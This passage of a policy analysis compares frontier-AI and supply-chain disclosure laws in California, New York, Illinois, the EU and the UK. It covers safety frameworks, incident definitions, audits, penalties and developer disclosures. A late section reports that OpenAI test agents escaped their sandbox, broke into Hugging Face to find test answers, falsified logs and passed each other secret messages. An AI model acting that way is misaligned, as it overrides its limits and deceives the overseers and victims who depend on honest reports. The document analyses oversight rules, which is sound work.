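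The content of the statement, however, is almost entirely up to the company. Under the Act, a statement "may include" information on six subjects, such as staff training and checks on suppliers. A company can also comply by stating that it took no steps. If it publishes nothing, the government can ask a court to order it to comply, but the Act sets no fine.

In 2019 an independent review of the Act, led by Frank Field, Maria Miller and Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, reported an estimate that about 40% of the businesses under the duty weren't complying. The figure is uncertain because the government had no complete list of those businesses, even though a visible threshold makes it possible to compile one.

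Large listed companies publish more often, but their statements aren't necessarily informative. The Financial Reporting Council, Britain's accounting regulator, examined a sample of 100 such companies for *Modern Slavery Reporting Practices in the UK* (2022). About one in ten had no statement, and only a third of the statements were clear and easy to read. Most of these companies therefore met the duty to publish, which an outsider can check in minutes, but did much less well on quality, which the Act hardly mentions.

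This pattern fits the idea that companies put little effort into content that the law only recommends. It isn't proof, because every company in the sample faced the same wording, and they might have written equally poor statements under a compulsory list. Australia's Modern Slavery Act of 2018 makes a similar list of subjects compulsory, and it also began without fines. Comparing statements from similar companies in the two countries would be a fairly direct test of whether companies disclose more when the list is compulsory, even without penalties.

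## What the frontier AI disclosure laws require, clause by clause

Britain's Modern Slavery Act only recommends what a company's statement should cover, while Australia's makes a similar list compulsory. The frontier AI laws also contain compulsory lists, but most of the entries are topics that developers can describe in their own way. Only a few are facts that a reader can check.

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws with much the same wording, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a "core regulatory template". The laws are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315.

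The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It leaves much of the detail to the European Commission's template for training-data summaries and to a code of practice, which developers can sign and follow to show that they comply. California's separate law on training data, AB 2013, is available in AGORA as *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*.

The table compares the five laws as of December 2026. A "large" developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

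| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
| Coverage | Models above 10²⁶ operations; more duties for large developers | Same | Same | General-purpose models; more duties above 10²⁵ operations | Generative AI released since 2022 and available to Californians |
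| Safety framework | Public; ten topics | Public; same topics "in detail" | Public; same topics | Full text to regulator; public summary only where needed | None |
| Report on each new model | Seven basic facts; large developers add four summaries | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries | Full report to regulator; public summary only where needed | Twelve items on training data |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Same as New York | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | None |
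| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same | Same | Public summaries may omit security details and commercial secrets | No clause |
| Conditions on redaction | Describe and justify; keep full text five years | Same | Same | Regulator receives full text | No clause |
| Exempt from public records law | Reports on incidents and internal use; staff complaints | Reports on incidents and internal use | Same as California, plus unredacted audits and audit papers | Regulators must protect confidential information | No clause |
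| Compliance audit | None | None | Yearly, by an independent third party | None, though the code usually calls for outside model evaluations | None |
| Who can seek fines | Attorney General | Attorney General; state office for missing registrations | Attorney General; state agency for missing registrations | European Commission | No clause |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None of its own |

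### Who has to comply

The three state laws count later training towards the computing threshold. If a company uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 4 × 10²⁵ to improve it by reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ puts the model above the threshold. This test is firmer than the one in New York City's hiring law, because a developer can't lower the figure after training the model. But outsiders can't see how much computing a developer used, and a private company may not publish its revenue.

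California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether people other than the developer can verify who falls under the law.

New York and Illinois also prohibit large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of their names, addresses, main owners and contacts. Each state will publish a list of the developers that have filed, so anyone can see which companies accept that the law applies to them and ask about those that are missing. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees. A large developer could easily pay that, but it has little reason to withhold the statement, which contains nothing about risks.

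The EU's training-compute threshold for its heavier duties is a tenth of the American one and has no revenue test. It is also more flexible, because a developer above it can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing one.

### Checkable facts and open descriptions

The state laws are most exact about what developers must report on new models. The seven basic facts, such as the release date and supported languages, leave little room for argument about what to disclose. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and other steps taken under their safety framework. A developer can include all this in a longer document, such as the system card that many companies already publish with a model.

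The framework itself must cover these ten topics:

- use of national, international and industry standards
- thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities
- measures to reduce the risks
- review of those measures before release or extensive internal use
- use of third-party assessors
- updates to the framework
- security of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- response to critical safety incidents
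- internal governance
- risks from the developer's own use of its models

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic. The law doesn't define an adequate risk assessment, name any test, or limit how high a danger threshold may be. A developer that never uses outside assessors could arguably comply by saying so.

New York changed the wording so that developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" the same ten topics. This gives the Attorney General a better argument against a one-paragraph answer. But "in detail" is vague, and a court would have to decide how much detail is enough.

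New York's more important addition may be the power of a new office in its Department of Financial Services to write rules implementing the law and consider further reporting or publication requirements. The office could therefore add the missing detail without a new statute. California's Office of Emergency Services has much narrower power, mainly to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports. Illinois has no general rulemaking clause like New York's.

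The EU's code is more specific about content. Signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also explain to the regulator why they consider a model's remaining risk acceptable. But they must publish summaries of their framework and model reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. EU officials may therefore learn more than American officials do, although the EU public is entitled to less information than the American public.

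Under all three state laws, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The clause doesn't require advance notice, so the version on the company's website could be out of date for most of a month.

### Which incidents count

The state laws define a critical safety incident as one of four events:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury
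- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control.

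These definitions are long and specific, but they leave out some serious events. If thieves steal a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the theft is not a critical safety incident. If a poisoner follows a model's expert instructions and kills 20 people, the developer probably doesn't have to report the deaths either, because they fall below the catastrophic threshold and nobody lost control of the model.

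SB 53's whistleblower protections use a slightly broader definition, which also covers the theft of model weights if it leads to property damage or loss. California's legislators chose the narrower definition for reports to the state, although they used the broader one elsewhere in the same bill.

New York narrowed its definition of a reportable incident after Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025. According to the National Law Review, that version's incidents included the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorised use of a frontier model. The amended text uses California's four events instead. New York kept its 72-hour deadline, so developers must report sooner there than in California.

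The event that starts a reporting deadline can matter more than the number of hours or days allowed. Suppose a developer's monitoring system flags strange behaviour on 1 March. By 5 March, staff have enough evidence for a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred, and they confirm it on 20 March.

| State | What starts the clock | Latest date the developer could argue for |
|---|---|---|
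| Illinois | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 8 March |
| New York | A determination "or" facts that support a reasonable belief | 23 March |
| California | Discovery of the incident | 4 April |

New York's text doesn't state which of its two starting points prevails. Illinois copied the 72-hour period but removed the first starting point, which resolves the ambiguity. California's regulator or courts might well decide that "discovery" happened before 20 March, but the word is vague enough to argue otherwise.

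The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code sets fixed deadlines: 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Signatories must therefore report a theft of weights even if nobody is injured.

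### Secrecy from the public and from the state

A developer decides for itself what to redact, much as oil and gas operators decided which fracturing chemicals to keep secret. The redaction must be "necessary" to protect one of the listed interests, and the developer must describe and justify it as far as the need for secrecy allows. These conditions are stricter than letting a company just write "proprietary". But none of the three state laws requires an official to approve a redaction or the developer to file the full text with the state, so a poorly justified redaction may go unchallenged.

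The incident reports go to state officials and do not have to be published. California exempts them from its public records law because, according to the legislature, they may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. From 1 January 2027, California's emergency office must instead produce a yearly public report with anonymised, combined information about incidents. New York's reports begin a year later, and Illinois's first is due by 1 January 2029.

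Large developers must also send officials summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, by default every three months. California lets a developer specify another "reasonable" schedule, while New York requires its office to agree to the change.

The secrecy clauses in both later laws appear to cite the wrong section. New York exempts internal-use assessments submitted under section 1421 from disclosure, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. Illinois exempts employee reports made under Section 30, but its whistleblower protections are in Section 20. A court would probably read both clauses as the drafters intended, but someone requesting the documents could use the error to argue for their release. A less exact phrase, such as "under this Act", would have avoided the problem.

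### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require frontier developers to hire independent auditors (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, a large developer must hire one every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published.

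The auditor's report must assess whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, evaluate the developer's internal controls and explain the audit's methods. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The required audit fills part of the verification gap that critics found in SB 53, but it covers only compliance with Section 10, which contains the rules on frameworks and published reports. Incident reporting is in Section 15, so the audit doesn't have to check whether the developer concealed an incident. The drafters seem to have expected the audit to cover incident reporting, since another clause lets Illinois accept a federal law as a substitute only if that law also requires audits of incident reporting.

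The auditor also checks the developer against the developer's own framework, so a developer with weak commitments can pass as easily as one with strong ones, perhaps more easily. The auditor sees the unredacted files, but the Act gives the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency access only to a redacted version of the auditor's report. They would need other legal powers to get the rest.

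### Penalties

Only large developers face the main fines under the three state laws. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must still publish the basic facts about a new model, report incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clauses don't cover that developer. F in the decision rule is therefore zero for that company unless another law applies.

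For a large developer with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million. New York or Illinois would have to prove about 200 violations to reach that sum. (The law firm Morrison Foerster, in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, gives New York's limit as $1 million per violation, but the statute allows $3 million after the first.)

The state laws are also unclear about how to count violations. They penalise a failure to publish "a compliant document", which suggests that a report missing four summaries counts as one violation rather than four. If courts read the laws this way, their numbered lists will make omissions easier to prove but not much more expensive.

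Members of the public can't sue over a missing or misleading report. SB 53 does let employees sue if a developer retaliates against them for reporting certain dangers or violations, and a court can award their legal fees if they win. This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Others have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The first version of the RAISE Act also prohibited retaliation, but the amended version does not.

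### Exact questions about training data

AB 2013 covers far more companies than the frontier laws because it has no computing or revenue threshold. It exempts only systems used solely for security, systems used solely to operate aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. A 2025 amendment, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, corrected the wording without changing the duties.

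The law lists twelve items that developers must disclose, including the sources or owners of their datasets, the number and types of data points, the period of collection and the dates the datasets were first used. Six of the items begin with "whether", including the one on copyrighted material, so a developer can often answer them truthfully and still tell the reader very little.

The law also requires only a "high-level summary of the datasets", wording that legislators adopted after objections to a fuller description. The phrase is ambiguous, so a company might list its sources together without showing which dataset came from which owner. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, however, considers a single collective summary arguably contrary to the law's text and purpose.

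The EU's template requires more specific information. A developer must name the main public datasets it used and list the 10% of scraped web domains from which it took the most content. Smaller companies can list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A newspaper could check whether its website was a major source, though a novelist still couldn't confirm that a model had trained on her book. The EU can also fine a developer for a poor summary, so if European summaries turn out better than Californian ones, the template may not be the only reason.

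### Why the drafters left so much open

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 made it less likely that another bill dictating how developers must control their models would succeed. SB 53 instead requires developers to publish how they manage risk and to follow what they publish. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the law adopts key elements of the report by the expert group formed after the veto. A California Legislature analysis shows that the Assembly inserted the text that became law, formally called the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, into SB 53 on 5 September 2025, only 24 days before Newsom signed it.

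New York made a similar change. According to MultiState, which tracks state legislation, the original RAISE bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a model if they determined that it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law, which followed negotiations with the governor, does not include this prohibition.

The politics of the veto only partly explain the open wording. Supporters of flexibility also have a good practical argument. Methods for testing frontier models change quickly, so a statute that named today's tests could soon be out of date. The large developers were already publishing frameworks, so the legislature could make this compulsory without deciding what good risk management looks like. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents the law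 as a set of "commonsense guardrails" that still encourage innovation.

Critics such as the advocacy group ARI object that California holds developers to commitments they write themselves. This can punish developers that commit to more, and so encourage vague commitments. Suppose one company promises an outside review of any model that scores above 50% on a danger test, and another promises to "consider outside review where appropriate". If both release a model that scores 60% without getting an outside review, the first has broken its framework and faces a fine of up to $1 million, while the second has probably complied.

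Other clauses reduce this problem somewhat. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, but statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. New York could also argue that the second company's promise isn't "in detail". Customers and investors may also notice a weak framework. But none of this sets a minimum for what a framework must promise.

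The argument about changing methods explains why the state laws name no tests, but it is less convincing as a reason for having no common format. Developers could list the tests they ran on a standard form without being told which tests to run. The legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in SB 53's findings. The law's reporting duties are mandatory, but apart from the list of basic facts they are hardly standardised.

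### Conflicting dates and possible federal changes

Published accounts differ on when Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Latham & Watkins gives 7 July 2026, but WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) gives 6 July, as do other law firms.

The starting dates reported for the Illinois law conflict less than they seem to. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Latham & Watkins adds that some duties, including the audit, begin a year later. Under the statute, registration begins in 2027 and the framework requirement in 2028. The clauses on model reports and incidents give no later date, so they presumably apply from 2027. If so, a large developer must summarise assessments made under its framework in 2027, a year before Illinois requires it to have one. In practice,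 California and New York will already require the framework.

New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the official code (New York State Senate, 2026).

Congress could still override (pre-empt) the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main federal attempts over the previous year: a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, a White House legislative framework in March, and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July. None of these is a statute. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary and doesn't replace any state duty.

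Several proposals in Congress would go further. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft in June. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft in September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. According to Broadband Breakfast, one clause would block "new substantive obligations" in the main areas the three state laws cover: openness about risks, outside audits and incident reporting.

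On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would let more protective state laws survive, but she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Under the outline, someone would have to decide whether, for example, New York's 72-hour deadline with a narrow definition is "more protective" than a longer federal deadline with a broad one. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress but that the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear.

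Federal officials have also influenced state laws without passing a statute. In early 2026, a Utah bill with the same computing threshold and a 15-day deadline for incident reports passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it considered the bill "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it next session (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

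## What developers have disclosed since the laws took effect

Only the Californian and EU laws have taken effect, so the evidence on how developers respond covers about a year and comes mostly from California. Judging what the laws changed requires knowing what developers published without them.

### Disclosure before the laws

In December 2025, Wan, Klyman and colleagues published *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a new edition of the index that the California expert report had cited. They scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point for disclosing a particular kind of information. Of the indicators, 34 concern the data, computing and other resources used to build a model, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use and effects.

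The researchers asked 23 companies to submit reports on their flagship models. Seven did, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources, with some help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which added almost 10 points to the average. The index covers flagship models as of May 2025, and the companies responded by September, so it mostly describes practice before Newsom signed SB 53.

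| Company | Score out of 100 | Change since 2024 | Who prepared the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Up | Company |
| Writer | 72 | Up | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Down by less than 10 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | Researchers |
| Google | 41 | −6 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | Researchers |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | Company |
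| Alibaba | 26 | New | Researchers |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | New | Researchers |
| xAI | 14 | New | Researchers |

(Some of the totals come from the news site Aigazine, and Mistral's follows from the overall average.)

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the two years are not directly comparable. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by stating that its model was capable of "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it trained the model to have. Four low-scoring companies also joined the index. Without them the average would be about 49, so they account for roughly half of the apparent fall. Some of the rest reflects a real drop in disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions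 in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the researchers approached in 2024 submitted a report, and 30% did in 2025. Companies that prepared their own reports averaged 54 points, while the others averaged 25. Writing a report probably leads a company to disclose more, but companies with more to disclose are presumably also more willing to write one.

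The three highest scorers may well fall outside the frontier laws. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed training compute of 6 × 10²³ operations, less than 1% of the American threshold. IBM put the total cost of its model at $10 million, far less than frontier training costs. Anthropic scored highest, at 46, among the large developers that the laws were written for.

A few indicators resemble SB 53's requirements. All 13 companies already published terms of use and described permitted and prohibited uses, so a 2026 report that lists a model's intended uses is little evidence of the law's effect. Seven companies disclosed risk thresholds. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested a model for risks before release and published the results with it. The requirement to summarise risk assessments could therefore change practice most at companies such as Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI, provided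 their models exceed the law's threshold.

### Safety frameworks in 2026

Twelve developers published safety frameworks after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, well before any law required them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of these frameworks and checked whether developers had told readers what they were changing.

Zhu took each commitment in an old version, such as a promise to test a model before release, and looked for its counterpart in the new one. A change counted as material if it altered something such as who must act, what triggers the duty or how strong the duty is. Zhu then checked what a reader would learn from the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. The strict count required the account to identify both the commitment and the direction of the change, while the lenient count required only a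 mention of the commitment or its general class.

Six developers issued new labelled versions after SB 53 took effect:

| New version | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved to another document | Changes missed on the strict count | Changes missed on the lenient count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 67% | 31% |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 2 | 81 | 11 | 67% | 42% |
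| Microsoft 2026 | 21 | 9 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI June 2026 | 44 | 24 | No account published | No account published |

SB 53's duty to justify material changes doesn't seem to have made revisions easier to follow. On the strict count, developers left 60% of the changes out of their accounts of three revisions before 2026, and 67% out of their accounts of the five later ones. Only two developers gave accounts in both periods. Anthropic left out 56% of changes in the first period and 67% in the second, while Google DeepMind left out 75% and then 48%.

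Across all the revisions Zhu traced, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, and developers were less likely to mention a weakening than a strengthening. Some changes removed numbers. Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold partly by the pace of AI research, giving twice the 2020–2024 pace as an example. A later version referred only to "historical rates", while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu's data don't show that the law caused such edits, since the share of weakenings was slightly higher before 2026 (78%) than after (72%), although a law that holds developers to their own words does give them a reason to make these changes.

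SB 53 required xAI to publish the missing justification for its June changes if the company counts as a large developer and the changes amount to a material modification. Zhu doesn't accuse xAI of a breach, and the statute doesn't define "material modification". Still, outsiders can notice that a justification is missing much more easily than they can tell that a published one is inadequate.

Zhu argues that California and the EU both ask for the wrong thing by requiring a justification, because a developer can explain why its framework changed without listing what changed. Across eight revisions, accounts with more separate items tended to miss fewer changes (a correlation of −.58), while longer accounts did little better than short ones (−.24). Neither figure is precise with so few revisions. A marked-up copy is more dependable. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, its marked-up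 copy showed all five material changes, while its written notes did not fully identify two of them. But a marked-up copy shows every edit alike, so the reader still has to work out which ones matter.

These figures depend heavily on AI models' judgement. A Claude model did the first round of coding, Zhu settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the documents independently. Two other Claude models rechecked a sample and often differed on whether an announcement was full or partial. But they put the strict rate at 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58% for the same sample.

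The figures may also include documents that the law doesn't cover. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, first issued in December 2025, and one of its clauses follows SB 53 almost word for word. The framework is probably the clearest example of a document that exists because of the law. By July 2026 Anthropic had issued four versions, each described in a changelog, but it had withdrawn the three earlier texts from its portal, so readers couldn't check the changelog against them.

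### Training-data statements under AB 2013

The effect of AB 2013 is easier to see, because large developers had previously disclosed so little about their data. Of the index's 12 indicators on how companies acquire data, Google met four, Anthropic three and OpenAI one. None met any of the five indicators on the data's size, languages, subject matter or availability. Yet all three posted statements when the law took effect.

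Shen and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Google's disclosures were brief and general, unlike Anthropic's. The law's list of twelve items therefore didn't guarantee a useful answer on each, at least when the law asked for only a "high-level summary".

Google had scored slightly better than Anthropic on data acquisition in the index, but it gave a vaguer statement under the law. The index asked narrower questions, such as which five public datasets contributed the most data, and companies knew that researchers would publish a score. Google may have answered the index more fully for these reasons. But the index's questions also differ in subject from the law's requirements, and one company's behaviour is weak evidence.

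A fair comparison of SB 53's detailed and open requirements would grade the answers in each developer's reports on both fixed items, such as languages and intended uses, and open ones, such as risk assessments. Readers would have to grade how informative each answer was, because a risk assessment takes more words to complete than a release date. The index and Zhu's study come close to this test, but neither carries it out.

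### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI sued California's Attorney General on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. According to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, the company made three constitutional claims: that the law compels speech, takes property without compensation and is too vague. In January it asked the court to block enforcement while the case continued, and argued that the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protection, as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports.

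Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law, probably on 4 March 2026. News reports date his order to 5 March, but MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) covered it the day before. He accepted that xAI faced a credible threat of enforcement, because the state wouldn't promise not to enforce the law against it. But to win its trade secrets argument, xAI had to show that the information it would have to disclose was secret and valuable, and the court found the argument too abstract (PPC Land). Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

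The law firm Jones Walker points out that the judge decided only that xAI hadn't met the high standard for emergency relief, not that the law is constitutional. xAI appealed. In July 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief urging the appeals court to uphold the ruling on the speech claim (Knight Institute).

The case shows a trade-off for drafters. If AB 2013 required a list of every dataset, xAI could hardly call it vague, but the company could more easily point to a particular secret it would lose. The "high-level summary" is easier to call vague and has made the law less informative, but it may be part of the reason the secrecy claim has failed so far.

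### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI was the first developer publicly accused of breaking SB 53. In early February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and for the first time rated a model's cybersecurity risk as "high" under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards the framework required. In the group's reading, a high cybersecurity rating triggers extra safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research.

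OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It argued that the safeguards apply only when high cyber risk is combined with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. But it also called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safety report published with the model had clarified it.

The Midas Project replied that OpenAI admits it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes, so it can't be sure the model lacked this ability. It also said that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

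SB 53 exposed OpenAI to a possible fine over what would otherwise have been a voluntary promise, though the Attorney General's Office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. The law's level of detail hardly mattered here, because the dispute was over OpenAI's own wording. An ambiguous framework makes a breach harder to prove and lets the developer settle the meaning after it has decided to release a model.

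OpenAI put its clarification in a report on one model. By September 2026, Zhu's collection still contained only two labelled versions of the Preparedness Framework, both from before the dispute. (Developers do sometimes edit a framework without changing its label, and Zhu found nine such replacements across the industry, two of them material.)

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI a second time, claiming that the company had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on loss of control, and had not done so for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the commitment is as clear as the group claims, this accusation is easier to test than the February one, because anyone can check whether the assessments were published. The February accusation depended on whether a model had an ability that nobody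 can measure well.

### The Hugging Face attack and the reporting clauses

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks switched off. The models were confined to a closed environment that only one service connected to the outside. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to their test (KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*).

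Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI disclosed its role within days. If SB 53 had covered the event and the 15 days had run from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to tell California. The 15 days could arguably have started earlier, since Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May.

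SB 53 probably didn't require a report at all:

| Event that a developer must report | What happened in July |
|---|---|
| Access to or theft of model weights, with death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Harm far below the law's threshold |
| Loss of control of a model, with death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was reported hurt |
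| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Agents falsified parts of their activity logs and left each other secret messages during a hacking test |

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. That is plainly right for the first three events but less clear for the fourth. The law excludes tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking, although KQED reports that the exclusion covers it. Most of the evidence about falsified logs also came after Snow spoke, in a late August report by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups.

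A lawyer for the state could therefore have argued that the fourth clause applied, although OpenAI could have replied that the deception didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

More precise drafting wouldn't have solved this problem. The definitions were already precise, but they tied loss of control to physical injury, and nobody was injured in the first widely known case. New York and Illinois use the same definitions, so a similar incident in 2027 would raise the same doubt there. The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have fitted the July attack much better because it had a clause on failures of technical controls. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack too.

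The EU's code is broader because its reporting clauses on cybersecurity breaches and property damage don't require an injury. But it is debatable whether those clauses cover an attack on another company by models being tested internally.

### How the public learned of the incidents

Even a reportable incident would not have become public through SB 53, because incident reports to the state are confidential. The public learned far more from Hugging Face, OpenAI, METR and Redwood. METR and Redwood described how about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack.

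But OpenAI set the limits of that investigation. Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had investigated and fixed the failure. Outsiders therefore learned in detail what the agents did, but much less about what managers knew and when. A legal duty to report could have covered those questions, but only if its drafters had included them.

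Reuters revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations. According to Mission Local, SB 53 covered none of these events. In late September, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

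ARI had predicted that California would have to rely on the media, tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. In these cases the information came from a victim, journalists and the companies themselves. The San Francisco Public Press reports that late amendments narrowed SB 53's whistleblower protection and left out thousands of employees, freelancers and outside partners, so insiders may be a weaker source than legislators hoped.

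A developer that reports nothing to California may have had no incidents, may have had serious ones that the definitions leave out, or may be breaking the law. The public faces the same uncertainty about New York employers that post no bias audit. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". California's first public summary of incident reports isn't due until 2027.

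### Official action so far
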